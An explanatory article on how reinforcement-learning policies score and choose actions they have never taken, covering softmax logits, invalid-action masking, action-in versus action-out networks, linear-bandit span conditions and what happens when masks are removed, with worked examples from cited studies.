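# How Reinforcement-Learning Policies Generalize to Newly Added Actions

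## What counts as a new action, and how does a policy choose among actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The standard theory assumes that the agent's set of available actions, its *action set*, stays the same. In practice the set often grows. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of shops that add products, robots that gain components and medical advice systems that have to cover newly discovered drugs. An agent trained on the old set then meets an action it has never taken. Whether it takes that action depends on a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were learned before the action was available.

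### States, rewards and values

For example, an office robot might collect empty cans. At each step it observes its *state*, here just whether its battery is high or low, and picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. It then reaches a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number such as +1 for each can or −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. The goal is a high *return*, the total reward over time. Searching on a low battery may earn a point now but lead to a three-point loss a minute later.

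Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away adds only about 3.5 to the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, gives a mathematical reason for this, that an endless sum of rewards may not be finite, and an intuitive one, that "cash now is better than cash later".

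The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in some state is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes that action there and follows its policy from then on. OpenAI defines it for any action, including one the policy would never pick, so an action the agent has never taken still has a true value, though the agent has no direct evidence of what it is.

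The agent usually generates its own evidence about which actions work. It acts, receives rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that did better than average more likely. Because the policy's choices determine its training data, a policy that relies too heavily on a few actions skews that data towards them, as Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) point out in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to force some exploration, for example by making the agent occasionally choose at random.

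The other source is a log of an earlier system's choices, such as years of recommendations by a shop's old software and the clicks on them. Researchers call that system the *logging policy*, and the actions it had some chance of choosing in a given state are its *support* there. Some projects use both sources. Chandak and colleagues had logs of 29 million clicks on a site for video tutorials and 1.75 billion clicks in a media-editing program, and used them to build simulated users for training their agents.

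### From scores to choices

A policy network does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each action a *score*, which can be any number, positive or negative. (Some networks have a separate output for each action, while others read a description of an action and return its score.) When a *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities, researchers call them *logits*. The softmax raises $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

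$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot's network scores searching at 2, waiting at 1 and recharging at 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.67 for searching, 0.24 for waiting and 0.09 for recharging.

Now suppose the battery is high, so recharging is pointless and the robot's designers forbid it in that state. They do this with a *mask*, which replaces the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number just before the softmax. Searching then has probability 0.73 and waiting 0.27. The network still computes a score of 0 for recharging, so if the designers lift the mask, recharging has probability 0.09. If the hidden score were 3 instead, lifting the mask would make recharging the most likely action,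 at 0.67. The robot behaves identically in both cases while the mask is on, so nobody could tell the hidden score by watching it.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to all of them changes nothing. It also gives every unmasked action some probability, so a large number of new actions can crowd out old ones. If the robot gets ten new actions that each score 0, well below waiting, together they take half of its choices. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action would never choose any of them.

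Training a policy network pushes the scores of its actions apart until the better actions score highest, but nothing ties those scores to an amount of reward. A high score therefore does not show that an action is good, even when the action is familiar. Other agents score actions by estimating their action values. These estimates are in units of reward, but no reward has ever corrected the estimate for an action that the agent has never taken.

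An old exploration method illustrates this. Suppose the true values of the actions are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate starts at +5. Whichever action the agent tries first gives a reward below 5, so its estimate drops and the agent switches to another action whose estimate is still 5. The agent ends up trying every action because the designer set all the initial estimates too high. The designer does this on purpose, but a trained network can assign an equally unfounded score by accident.

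### Four ways for an action to be never taken

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as *valid* in a state when its preconditions hold and it does not lead to catastrophe, such as walking into lava. Many valid actions are still poor choices, and the agent has to learn which ones from experience. One can tell from the rules alone that an invalid action, such as opening a door when none is nearby, will achieve nothing useful. Some actions are invalid in nearly every state but essential in a few. For example, an agent can descend a staircase only when it is standing on one.

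**Masked actions.** Strategy games often use action masks. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains that designers combine the actions of every state into one list, which for Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, most of them invalid at any given moment. In the paper's small test game, an agent that picks a unit to command at random on the largest map picks a valid one about 0.3% of the time. Soldiers in that game are produced by barracks. If an agent trained only on openings without a barracks, every order to produce a soldier would be masked, but its network would still have an output for that order. Once a barracks was built, the order would become available with whatever score the network gave it.

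Huang and Ontañón also show how masking affects learning, using an example in which four actions have equal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the learning signal is +0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. With the third action masked, the signals are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the reward has no direct effect on the masked action's score.

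A masked action can still be valid. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) studies how masks can also build human expertise into training in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. If the expert is wrong, the mask may hide the best available action.

**Untried actions** were available to whoever gathered the data but do not appear in the data. For example, a shop may have stocked a brand of kettle for years without its old recommender ever showing it to a certain type of customer. If the kettle was in the logging policy's support, meaning the recommender had some chance of showing it to those customers, a longer log will eventually include it, but if the chance was zero, further logging by the same system will not help.

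One way to handle a new action is to add an output to the policy network. Suppose the shop starts selling a new kettle, and its recommender is a network with one output per product. An engineer has to add an output for the kettle, with new weights. Chandak and colleagues use this procedure as one of their baselines, adding new parameters to the existing policy and copying the old ones over unchanged. The kettle's first score then depends on how the engineer set the new weights, not on any information about kettles. Adding outputs isn't always possible. In the maze experiments of *Breaking the Grid* (2026), the design of the networks ruled it out for trained policies.

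Language models can also gain actions in this way. Their ordinary actions are *tokens*, the fragments of text they write one after another. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) adds actions that operate directly on outside environments. These actions bring new parameters, and the model may not use the actions to solve problems, so the paper also proposes a training method that encourages the model to explore them.

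**New actions that arrive with a description.** Jain and colleagues give the example of someone making a salad with unfamiliar tools, who sees that one has a thin edge, infers that it is probably sharp, and uses it to cut the vegetables. Their agents do something similar in a physics puzzle, where they place tools so that a ball rolls to a target. Their method converts a recording of a test ball bouncing off each tool into a vector, and the policy network uses that vector and the state to score the tool. The network scores tools that were absent from training in the same way.

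A tool added to a software agent usually belongs here as well. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines such an agent's action set as free text plus actions that call outside tools, such as a search engine, or change an environment. If a developer connects a calendar and supplies a paragraph describing what it does, the model can call the calendar by writing the right words, so it needs no new output.

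Whether a new action is a fresh output or a described action can therefore depend on the network's design. The same new kettle is a fresh output for one recommender and a described action for another that takes price, category and brand as inputs. A description helps only to the extent that it connects the new action to old ones. Chandak and colleagues do not expect their method, which infers such connections from experience, to work well when a shop opens a completely new product category.

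### Preference, performance and adaptation

Studies of never-taken actions measure different things that are easily confused. One is *preference*, the probability the policy gives the action before any further training. Zabounidis and colleagues measure it at states the agent has not yet reached. An untrained network with $n$ actions gives each a probability of about $1/n$. If an action has been invalid in every state the agent has visited and its probability is far below $1/n$, then training in other states has pushed it down.

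*Performance* is the return that the agent earns once the action is available. Preference alone does not determine it. Huang and Ontañón count invalid choices separately from return. On their smallest map, agents without masks that lost a full point for every invalid choice stopped making such choices but earned no return. Agents with neither masks nor a penalty still made about five invalid choices per game and earned around 30, compared with 40 for agents with masks.

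Researchers call a test *zero-shot* when the agent gets no further training on the new actions. Jain and colleagues train on about half of the available actions, use a quarter to tune the method and keep the last quarter for the test. In their main experiments, every action available at test time is unseen. This is a demanding test of choosing well among new actions, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose a new action over a familiar one. They also ran tests that mix seen and unseen tools, which are closer to the cases of the shop and the software agent, where the old options remain.

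In principle, a new action cannot lower the best return an agent could achieve, since the agent could ignore it. If performance falls after an action is added, the policy's choices are the cause. Chandak and colleagues expect such a fall because the agent has no information about when the new actions are useful and may at first use them at the wrong times.

*Adaptation* is how quickly the agent improves with more training on the enlarged or changed action set. In one of Jain and colleagues' ball puzzles, policies trained from scratch on the new tools needed around 3 million steps to match what the description-reading policy did with no extra training. A conventional policy that kept its earlier layers and relearned only the last one needed more than 1 million.

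Preference and adaptation affect each other, because an agent that samples from its policy learns about an action mostly by taking it. If the action's probability is 1 in 10,000, the first try takes 10,000 steps on average, and the agent learns little from one try. Meanwhile, the return shows no sign of a problem, because its curve is equally flat whether the policy is ignoring a useless new action or a very good one. Telling these cases apart requires checking the probabilities or separately testing the action's true value.

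## Where does the score of a never-taken action come from?

The score of a never-taken action depends on the network's design, since no reward corrects it. Some networks have separate weights for each action, some take a description of the action as input, and some score the state that the action leads to.

### One output per action

The usual design for a small action set ends in a layer with one output per action. The earlier layers turn the state into a vector of numbers, the *state features* $\phi(s)$, which all actions share. Each action $a$ also has its own vector of weights $w_a$. In the notation of Zabounidis and colleagues, its score is

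$$z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$$

which means multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a network has two features and three actions, and a mask blocks the third action throughout training. In some state, the trained network computes the features (4, 2). The first action has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1), so they score 4 and 2. The masked action still has its random starting weights, so its score in this state depends only on that initial draw. If the weights are (0.1, −0.2), its score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and lifting the mask gives it a probability of about 0.016. If they are (0.9, 0.4), its score is 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, and lifting the mask makes it the most likely action, with a probability of about 0.57.

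The masked action's weights don't change because training updates them in proportion to the action's learning signal, which is zero under a mask. Some training set-ups also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would pull the masked action's weights towards zero. The score can still change, because training on the other actions changes the features. Before training, the features in the same state might have been (0.2, 0.1), and the masked action with weights (0.9, 0.4) would have scored 0.22. Training then raised its score to 4.4 without changing its weights.

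The masked action's score also varies from state to state. Where the features are (2, 4), the trained actions score 2 and 4 and the masked action scores 3.4, which gives it a probability of 0.33. Its weights (0.9, 0.4) are close to the first action's weights (1, 0), so it tends to score well in the states where the first action does. This resemblance is due to chance, though someone who lifted the mask might think the network had learned that the two actions were alike.

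How often a masked action scores highest depends on the size of the starting weights. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the masked action's score with features (4, 2) has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{4^2+2^2} \approx 4.5\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, it beats the best trained action, which scores 4, about 19% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it practically never does.

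If the starting weights are very small, a masked action keeps a score near 0, which should be a middling score because the learning signals for the unmasked actions add up to zero, as in the example from Huang and Ontañón. Whatever one action's weights gain, the others lose, so the average score of the trained actions stays near 0. For example, the two trained actions might end up with weights (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which give scores of 1 and −1 in the state with features (4, 2). Lifting the mask would then give the third action a probability of 0.24, well below the good action's and above the bad one's. The weight changes cancel out exactly with plain gradient steps but only roughly with Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight separately.

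All of this assumes that invalid actions are masked. Without a mask, the agent tries them, and training lowers their scores through the shared features, even in states where those actions would be useful.

Networks that estimate action values often have a final layer with a separate entry for each action, much like a table. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, call this design "action-out". It needs only one pass through the network to compute the values of all actions. But many layers process the state, while the action comes in only at the last one, so the network learns little about other actions from a reward for one.

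### Reading a description of the action

Tavakoli and colleagues use the term "action-in" for a network that takes a description of the action as input. The network uses the same weights for all actions, so every reward adjusts the weights that will later score a new action.

Suppose a recommender's only input is a kettle's price, and it has learned to score a kettle priced at 20 as 1 and a kettle priced at 40 as 3. A new kettle priced at 30 will probably score about 2, because networks tend to vary smoothly between their training examples. Beyond those examples, many networks continue in a straight line, which would give a new kettle priced at 200 a score of 19. That kettle would score higher than every familiar one, though nothing in the data supports its score.

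Tavakoli and colleagues give some evidence that this sharing helps. They trained agents on simulated robots with up to 38 controls and allowed three settings for each control, which makes $3^{38}$ possible actions, about 1.35 quintillion. No agent can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so almost every action the network scores is one the agent has never taken, yet the agents still learned to control the robots. However, each setting of each control appears constantly in training, so these actions are new combinations of familiar parts. When Tavakoli and colleagues used an action-out network instead, the computation became impossible for the large action sets, and results were worse even on moderate ones.

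An action-in network needs a separate pass to score each action, so an agent with quintillions of actions can score only a sample. Tavakoli and colleagues tested the effect of this limit in a toy problem with two peaks of reward, one higher than the other. A standard method that adjusts its choice in small steps toward higher scores settled on the lower peak, although its value network had learned the rewards accurately enough. A version that also sampled candidate actions from the whole range found the higher peak. An agent may therefore miss a never-taken action that its network would score highly and correctly, because it never computes that action's score.

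### Scoring the outcome

An agent can also predict the state that an action leads to and score that state. This requires a *state value* $V(s)$, the total discounted reward expected from state $s$ onwards. The score of an action is then its immediate reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.

Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery is low, and its designers add a new action, swapping the battery for a spare, with a reward of −1. The robot has learned state values of 10 for a high battery and 7 for a low one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, swapping scores −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while waiting for a can scores 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 if no can arrives and the battery stays low. The robot therefore prefers swapping to waiting the first time it can swap. The 8 is probably too low, because the robot learned its state values before it could swap batteries, and being able to swap increases the reward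 it can expect.

Researchers in automated planning use this design because their action sets change with every problem. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the task is to stack blocks into a given arrangement. "Put block 12 on block 9" is an action in a problem with 17 blocks but not in a problem with seven, so a policy with one output for each action in the seven-block problem could not represent it. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, 2025) therefore trained networks that read the current state together with a possible next state and return a logit for that pair. A softmax over all possible next states gives the policy.

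Their policies trained on Blocksworld problems with four to seven blocks, then solved all 23 test problems, which had eight to 17 blocks. In another domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Training used up to nine balls, and policies from one of the two training methods solved all 20 tests with 12 to 50 balls. Across ten domains, policies that always picked the most probable next state solved 192 or 193 of 220 test problems, depending on the training method. Several of the failures were unrelated to new actions. In one domain, for example, the type of network used could not compute whether a vehicle carrying a package was already in the right city.

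One requirement of this design is a model of the new action, meaning some way to tell which state it leads to. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that their policies need to know all possible next states, which the rules of a planning problem provide. A robot in a real office would have to learn to predict them, and a model trained only on the old actions has no data on the new one. The agent would then be guessing the new action's effect instead of its value.

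An action's effects can be easier to learn than its value. *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (2020) trains values for pairs of a state and a next state, plus an *inverse dynamics model*, which finds the action that leads from one to the other. In a small test that shuffled the labels of four actions, the old values were still right, so only the inverse model had to be retrained, and the agent recovered much faster than one with ordinary action values. *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (2016) applies the same idea to robots. The policy picks an action in a simulator, the simulator predicts the resulting observation, and an inverse model finds the real robot's action that comes closest to producing it. The real robot may have a different number of controls from the simulated one. Both methods need practice with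 the new actions only to learn what those actions do.

The value function must also have trained on states like the ones the new action leads to. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested policies in a domain where the agent must collect spanners on its way down a corridor to tighten nuts at the end. An agent that arrives with too few spanners is stuck for good. The policies solved only 68% or 82% of the test problems, failing when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. When the researchers replaced the learned values with exact ones, which were also correct for states where the agent is stuck, the policy solved every problem. They suspect that training had sampled those states too rarely.

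Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a perfect model does not remove this requirement. They studied agents that learn from a log and then practise in a model of the environment, in short runs that start from logged states. The agent can reach some states only on the last step of a run. It never acts from those states, so nothing corrects their values, yet the values of earlier states depend on them. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most tasks. Those methods penalized uncertainty in the model, which had hidden the problem, and a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize. The value estimates exploded although the rewards stayed below 10, a case of the overestimation that untried actions often cause.

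Scoring outcomes is also slow, because the network has to process every possible next state. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found that it took 4 to 18 times as long as running a network that reads the current state once and scores all the available actions. They trained both kinds of network on optimal plans from a planning program. For each state in a plan, the data contained only the action the program chose and the number of steps to the goal, so the other actions were untried.

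The networks that scored actions directly did badly. They predicted the number of steps remaining after the teacher's action well, with average errors between 0.5 and 2.2 steps. But their predictions for the other actions differed from their prediction for the teacher's action by only 0.7 to 1.0 on average, so they often gave every action the same score and then chose at random. The networks had learned how far each state was from the goal, which was enough to fit the data without distinguishing between actions. In Blocksworld, with one type of network, the version that scored actions solved problems only up to size 5, while the version that scored outcomes reached size 52.

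Müller and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the predicted cost of an action the teacher had not taken was less than one step above the cost of the teacher's action. The same type of network then reached size 54. On problems from a planning competition, it solved 58% of the tests, against 27% for the version that scored outcomes. The improvement came from assuming, without trying the other actions, that they were worse than the teacher's. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that some may be as good. The assumption does no harm when the aim is to copy an optimal teacher, but the same penalty would give a low score to an excellent action that the teacher never had the chance to take.

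### When do the data settle the value?

These designs all fill gaps in the data with something else, such as random weights or an assumption about similarity. There are also cases where the data alone determine the value of a never-taken action. The simplest case to analyse is a *linear bandit*, a problem with a single step in which the expected reward is linear in known features:

$$r(s,a) = x(s,a)^\top \theta$$

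Here $x(s,a)$ is a vector that describes the state and the action together, and $\theta$ is a vector of unknown weights. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) uses this setup for learning from a fixed log.

Suppose an agent has tried three of four tools in the same state, without noise:

| Tool | Short | Long | Red | Blue | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
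| Short red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Long blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

Going from red to blue adds 1, and going from short to long adds 2. If these effects are additive, the long blue tool is worth 4. The vector for long blue equals long red plus short blue minus short red, so any weights that fit those three tools' values give long blue a value of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

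The *span* of the observed feature vectors is the set of all vectors one can build by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If a new action's features lie in this span, the data determine its value. If they lie outside it, there are always different weights that fit the data equally well but give the new action different values. For instance, being both long and blue might have an effect beyond the separate effects of length and colour. The table then needs a fifth column, with a 1 for the long blue tool and a 0 for the others. The data don't constrain the weight on this column, so the value of the long blue tool could be 4, 40 or −10.

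Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, study agents that can test only some items but have to choose among others. One of their examples is a bartender who lets a customer taste affordable whiskeys to decide which expensive one to recommend. They note that unbiased estimates, which are right on average, generally require the items to choose from to lie in the span of the testable items. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption for this problem.

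Fiez and colleagues estimate differences between items, and a difference can lie in the span even when the items themselves do not. Suppose the agent has tried only the two short tools. It doesn't know what length is worth, so it doesn't know the value of either long tool. But the difference between long blue and long red is the same as between short blue and short red, so long blue is better by 1. The agent can therefore rank the new tools correctly, but it can't tell whether a new tool is better than a familiar one.

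With noisy rewards, the span condition becomes a matter of degree. If the agent tries each of the three tools once, the estimate for long blue combines three noisy measurements, so its variance is three times that of a single one. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) considers agents that start with a log and then act, and counts the directions in feature space that the log barely covers. If the log covers hardly any directions, the agent is effectively in the same position as one with no log.

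The three observed tools cannot show whether effects add up, and some researchers assume that they do. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) uses the logs of an old ranking system to estimate how well a new one would do. There are 30,240 ways to fill five places on a results page from ten documents, but only 50 pairs of a document and a place. If the value of a page is the sum of the values of its pairs, a log can determine the value of a page that was never shown. The assumption rules out interactions, such as a result that is useless because a near-copy of it appears just above. The guarantee also holds only if the old system had some chance of showing every page that the new system might choose.

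The span condition also explains why masked actions have random scores. A network with one output per action has a separate block of weights for each action, so $x(s,a)$ has the state features in the block for $a$ and zeros everywhere else. Data on other actions have only zeros in a never-taken action's block, so that action is always outside the span, and gradient training leaves its weights at their random starting values. An action-in network can have the same problem with individual features. If every kettle in training had a cord, the weight on "cordless" is still at its random starting value when the first cordless kettle arrives.

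In real networks the features are learned, and the values are rarely linear in any features a designer could specify, so the condition is only a rough guide. Some researchers who study growing action sets assume only that similar actions have similar effects, which can at best narrow a new action's value to a range.

Problems with many steps are harder still. A log records the reward at each step, but an action's value also depends on later choices, which the logging policy may have made differently. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that, even with linear features, some problems with $H$ steps and $d$ features require on the order of $(d/2-1)^{H/2}$ samples to estimate the value of a single given policy. With 22 features and 20 steps, that is about ten billion. The proof uses two environments, one where the policy is worth 0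 and one where it is worth 1. They differ only near the last step, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows, so a log of ordinary size looks the same in both. These are worst cases, and most practical problems should be easier. But they show that covering the features, which is enough in a one-step problem, does not guarantee a usable estimate when there are many steps.

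## What happens when invalid-action masks are removed from a trained policy?

Masking requires information about which actions are valid. The rules of a game or simulator supply it, but a physical robot may have no equivalent, so an agent trained with a mask in simulation may have to work without one. A programmer can also leave the mask out by accident. In SB3-Contrib, a software package for training agents, masks apply automatically during learning but are optional afterwards, according to its documentation, so the policy still returns an action if the programmer forgets the mask.

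When the masks are removed, the policy starts choosing among actions that it could not take in those states during training. How well it performs depends on how training affected the scores of the masked actions.

### The learning signal behind a mask

In Huang and Ontañón's four-action example, the masked action's learning signal is zero whatever reward the agent earns. The learning algorithm calculates how a small change in each score would affect the probability of the chosen action. Raising the masked action's score from 1.0 to 1.1 doesn't affect that probability, because the mask replaces either score with the same large negative number.

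Huang and Ontañón prove that the update computed with invalid-action masking is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In each state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies. The proof does not cover the policy after the mask is removed, because training only improved its choices among the valid actions.

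If the mask bars an action in every training state, its score depends on its random starting weights and on features shaped by the other actions. But most masked actions are allowed in some states, and training changes their weights there. Suppose a network computes the features (1, 2) at a staircase and (2, 1) in a corridor, and the mask allows descending only at the staircase. Descending there leads to good rewards, so training moves the action's weights towards the staircase features, say to (1, 2). Descending then scores 1 + 4 = 5 at the staircase, but it also scores 2 + 2 = 4 in the corridor, where the agent has never tried it. If the only other action in the corridor, walking on, scores 3, removing the mask gives descending a probability of 0.73 there.

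Zabounidis and colleagues found this pattern in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Early in training, their masked agents gave descending a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. Because the mask blocked the action, these probabilities were harmless, but nothing corrected them.

### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents in microRTS, a small strategy game. The agent earns 1 point when its worker picks up resources and another when the worker brings them to its base. A game lasts at most 200 steps, and a return of 40 counts as solving it. Each order has eight parts, such as the location of the unit to command, the type of order and the direction to move. The mask covered only the unit's location and the target of an attack, so the agents learned the other six parts by trial and error even with the mask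 on.

The results are averages over four random seeds, meaning four separate training runs:

| Map | Return with the mask | Return after removing it | Orders per game to an invalid location, mask removed | Best return for agents trained without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

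On the largest map, about 150 of up to 200 orders went to invalid locations, so roughly a quarter were valid. An agent choosing locations at random would pick a valid one about 0.3% of the time. The policy's unmasked scores therefore contained a good deal of information about where the agent's units were, probably because the mask never blocked any location permanently. It allowed a square whenever the worker stood there, and training raised that square's score if commanding the worker there led to reward.

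Part of the decline on larger maps occurs because they have more squares to choose from. If the logit of the worker's square is 4 higher than that of every other square, the policy picks it with probability 0.78 on a 4×4 map, which has 15 other squares, but only 0.09 on a 24×24 map, which has 575. The number of squares cannot explain all of the decline, because the return was about the same on the two largest maps.

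Invalid orders in this game only waste a turn, which helps explain how an agent could waste three quarters of its turns and still earn 17 points. Invalid orders would have done more harm if they could have lost the agent its worker.

Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on the same maps, also with four seeds, and got a much worse result. After they removed the mask, agents trained in the standard way worked slightly on the smallest map and earned nothing on the others. They trained for a million steps, twice as long as Huang and Ontañón. Longer training gives the features, and therefore the scores of masked actions, more time to change, but neither team tested whether this explains the gap. The two set-ups probably differed in other ways too. With the mask on, Hou and colleagues' standard agents averaged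 only 34. Their agents trained with a small penalty instead of a mask earned more than 30 on the 10×10 map, where Huang and Ontañón's agents earned 0.5 with the same penalty.

The disagreement is not very surprising, because standard masked training does not optimize the scores of invalid actions. An agent may keep some of its skill without the mask, but not reliably.

### Updating the barred scores anyway

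In what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, a programmer applies the mask when the agent chooses an action but not when computing the update. In the four-action example, the agent still can't choose the third action, but that action gets the same signal of −0.25 as it would without a mask, so its score falls even though the agent has not tried it.

Huang and Ontañón regarded this as a flawed shortcut because the update uses a different policy from the one that chose the actions. With the mask on, the agents still did well, with returns between 38.5 and 59.6, but their policies changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for standard masking.

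Hou and colleagues argue that the update is legitimate. They show that it equals the standard masked update plus a term that acts on the total probability of the barred actions. The weight of this term is

$$c = \frac{\hat{A}}{I}$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is how much better than expected the agent's action turned out, and $I$ is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to valid actions. When $\hat{A}$ is positive, the term lowers the probability of invalid actions.

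When a choice turns out worse than expected, however, $\hat{A}$ is negative and the same term raises that probability. If the agent's expectations are accurate, the two effects cancel on average in a single update, so the equation alone does not guarantee low scores for barred actions. Both teams trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that takes several small steps on each batch of experience. After the first step, the policy already favours the better choices in the batch, so the effects no longer cancel and the barred actions' scores fall overall. This probably explains why the method worked.

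In Hou and colleagues' tests, agents with naive masking still earned about 30 after the mask was removed. A third method did even better. It also lets the masked policy choose the actions, but it multiplies each learning signal by the action's unmasked probability divided by its masked probability. In the four-action example, that ratio is 0.25 / 0.33 = 0.75. This correction makes the update estimate how well the unmasked policy would do, so training improves the policy that will be used without the mask.

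These methods teach the agent to avoid masked actions without ever trying them. This is useful when the mask encodes the rules of a game. But if an expert masked good actions by mistake, the same training would lower their scores, and removing the mask later would not restore them.

### Training without a mask

The oldest alternative to a mask is a penalty for each invalid choice. In Huang and Ontañón's tests, a penalty of 0.01 points worked perfectly on the 4×4 map, but on larger maps no penalty size raised the return above 1. Most penalized agents had stopped giving invalid orders but still earned almost nothing, presumably because they settled on valid orders that achieved nothing. On the 10×10 map, agents without a mask needed between 1.6% and 3.4% of the training run to earn their first point, compared with 0.05% for masked agents. By then, many of the unmasked agents had learned that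 acting mostly lost them points.

Zabounidis and colleagues offer another explanation for why training without a mask goes badly. In Craftax, descending is valid only when the agent stands on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor, so almost every attempt early in training fails. A failed attempt has no penalty beyond the lost turn, but another action would have been more useful, and training therefore lowers the score of descending. Because all states share the same features and weights, the score also falls at ladders the agent has not reached yet.

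Their theorem concerns a network with one output per action, fixed features $\phi(s)$ and $n$ actions that start out equally likely. Take an action $a$ that is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and an unvisited state $s^*$ where it is valid. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. In every visited state, the invalid action is worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
2. The features at $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that $\phi(s^*)^\top \mathbb{E}[c(s)\phi(s)] > 0$. The average runs over visited states, and $c(s)$ is the action's probability there times how much worse it is than the policy's average choice.

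Each update then lowers the action's score at $s^*$ by the learning rate times the quantity in the second condition. If these reductions add up to $K_T$ after $T$ updates, the theorem states that

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

If every score starts at 0, the numerator is $e^{-K_T}$, because the action's score has fallen by $K_T$. The denominator is the sum of the exponentials of all $n$ scores, so it starts at $n$. It never drops below $n$, because the changes in the scores add up to zero, and raising some equal numbers while lowering others by the same total never reduces the sum of their exponentials. With 43 actions and a total reduction of 5, the probability is at most 0.00016, compared with 0.023 at the start.

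Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the formula only gives a bound that is exponential in $K_T$. Each addition to $K_T$ is proportional to the action's remaining probability in the visited states. As the action becomes rarer there, the agent tries it less often and each update suppresses it less. In the simplest case, with plain gradient steps, the probability would shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$, which is still a large reduction over millions of steps.

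Many algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The theorem's version for this case guarantees a minimum probability of $\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. One of the paper's own set-ups uses $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so even with a largest reward of only 1, the guaranteed minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. The probabilities in actual agents may stay well above this minimum.

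The experimental results are consistent with the direction of the theorem. When agents trained on Craftax without masks, the probability of descending at a ladder fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In a smaller game, the probability of opening a door next to the agent fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Agents trained with masks gave each action a probability of about 0.5 or more in the states where it was valid.

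The damage was mostly temporary. After a billion steps, the strongest type of network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. Unmasked agents eventually stood on enough ladders to relearn the value of descending. An agent whose training ends before it reaches a ladder cannot relearn this, even if it encounters one after deployment.

### Learning to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose keeping the mask during training and teaching the network to predict it. They add a small output for each action that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state, and they train these outputs on the true mask. When the true mask is no longer available, the agent blocks every action whose estimated probability is below 0.5.

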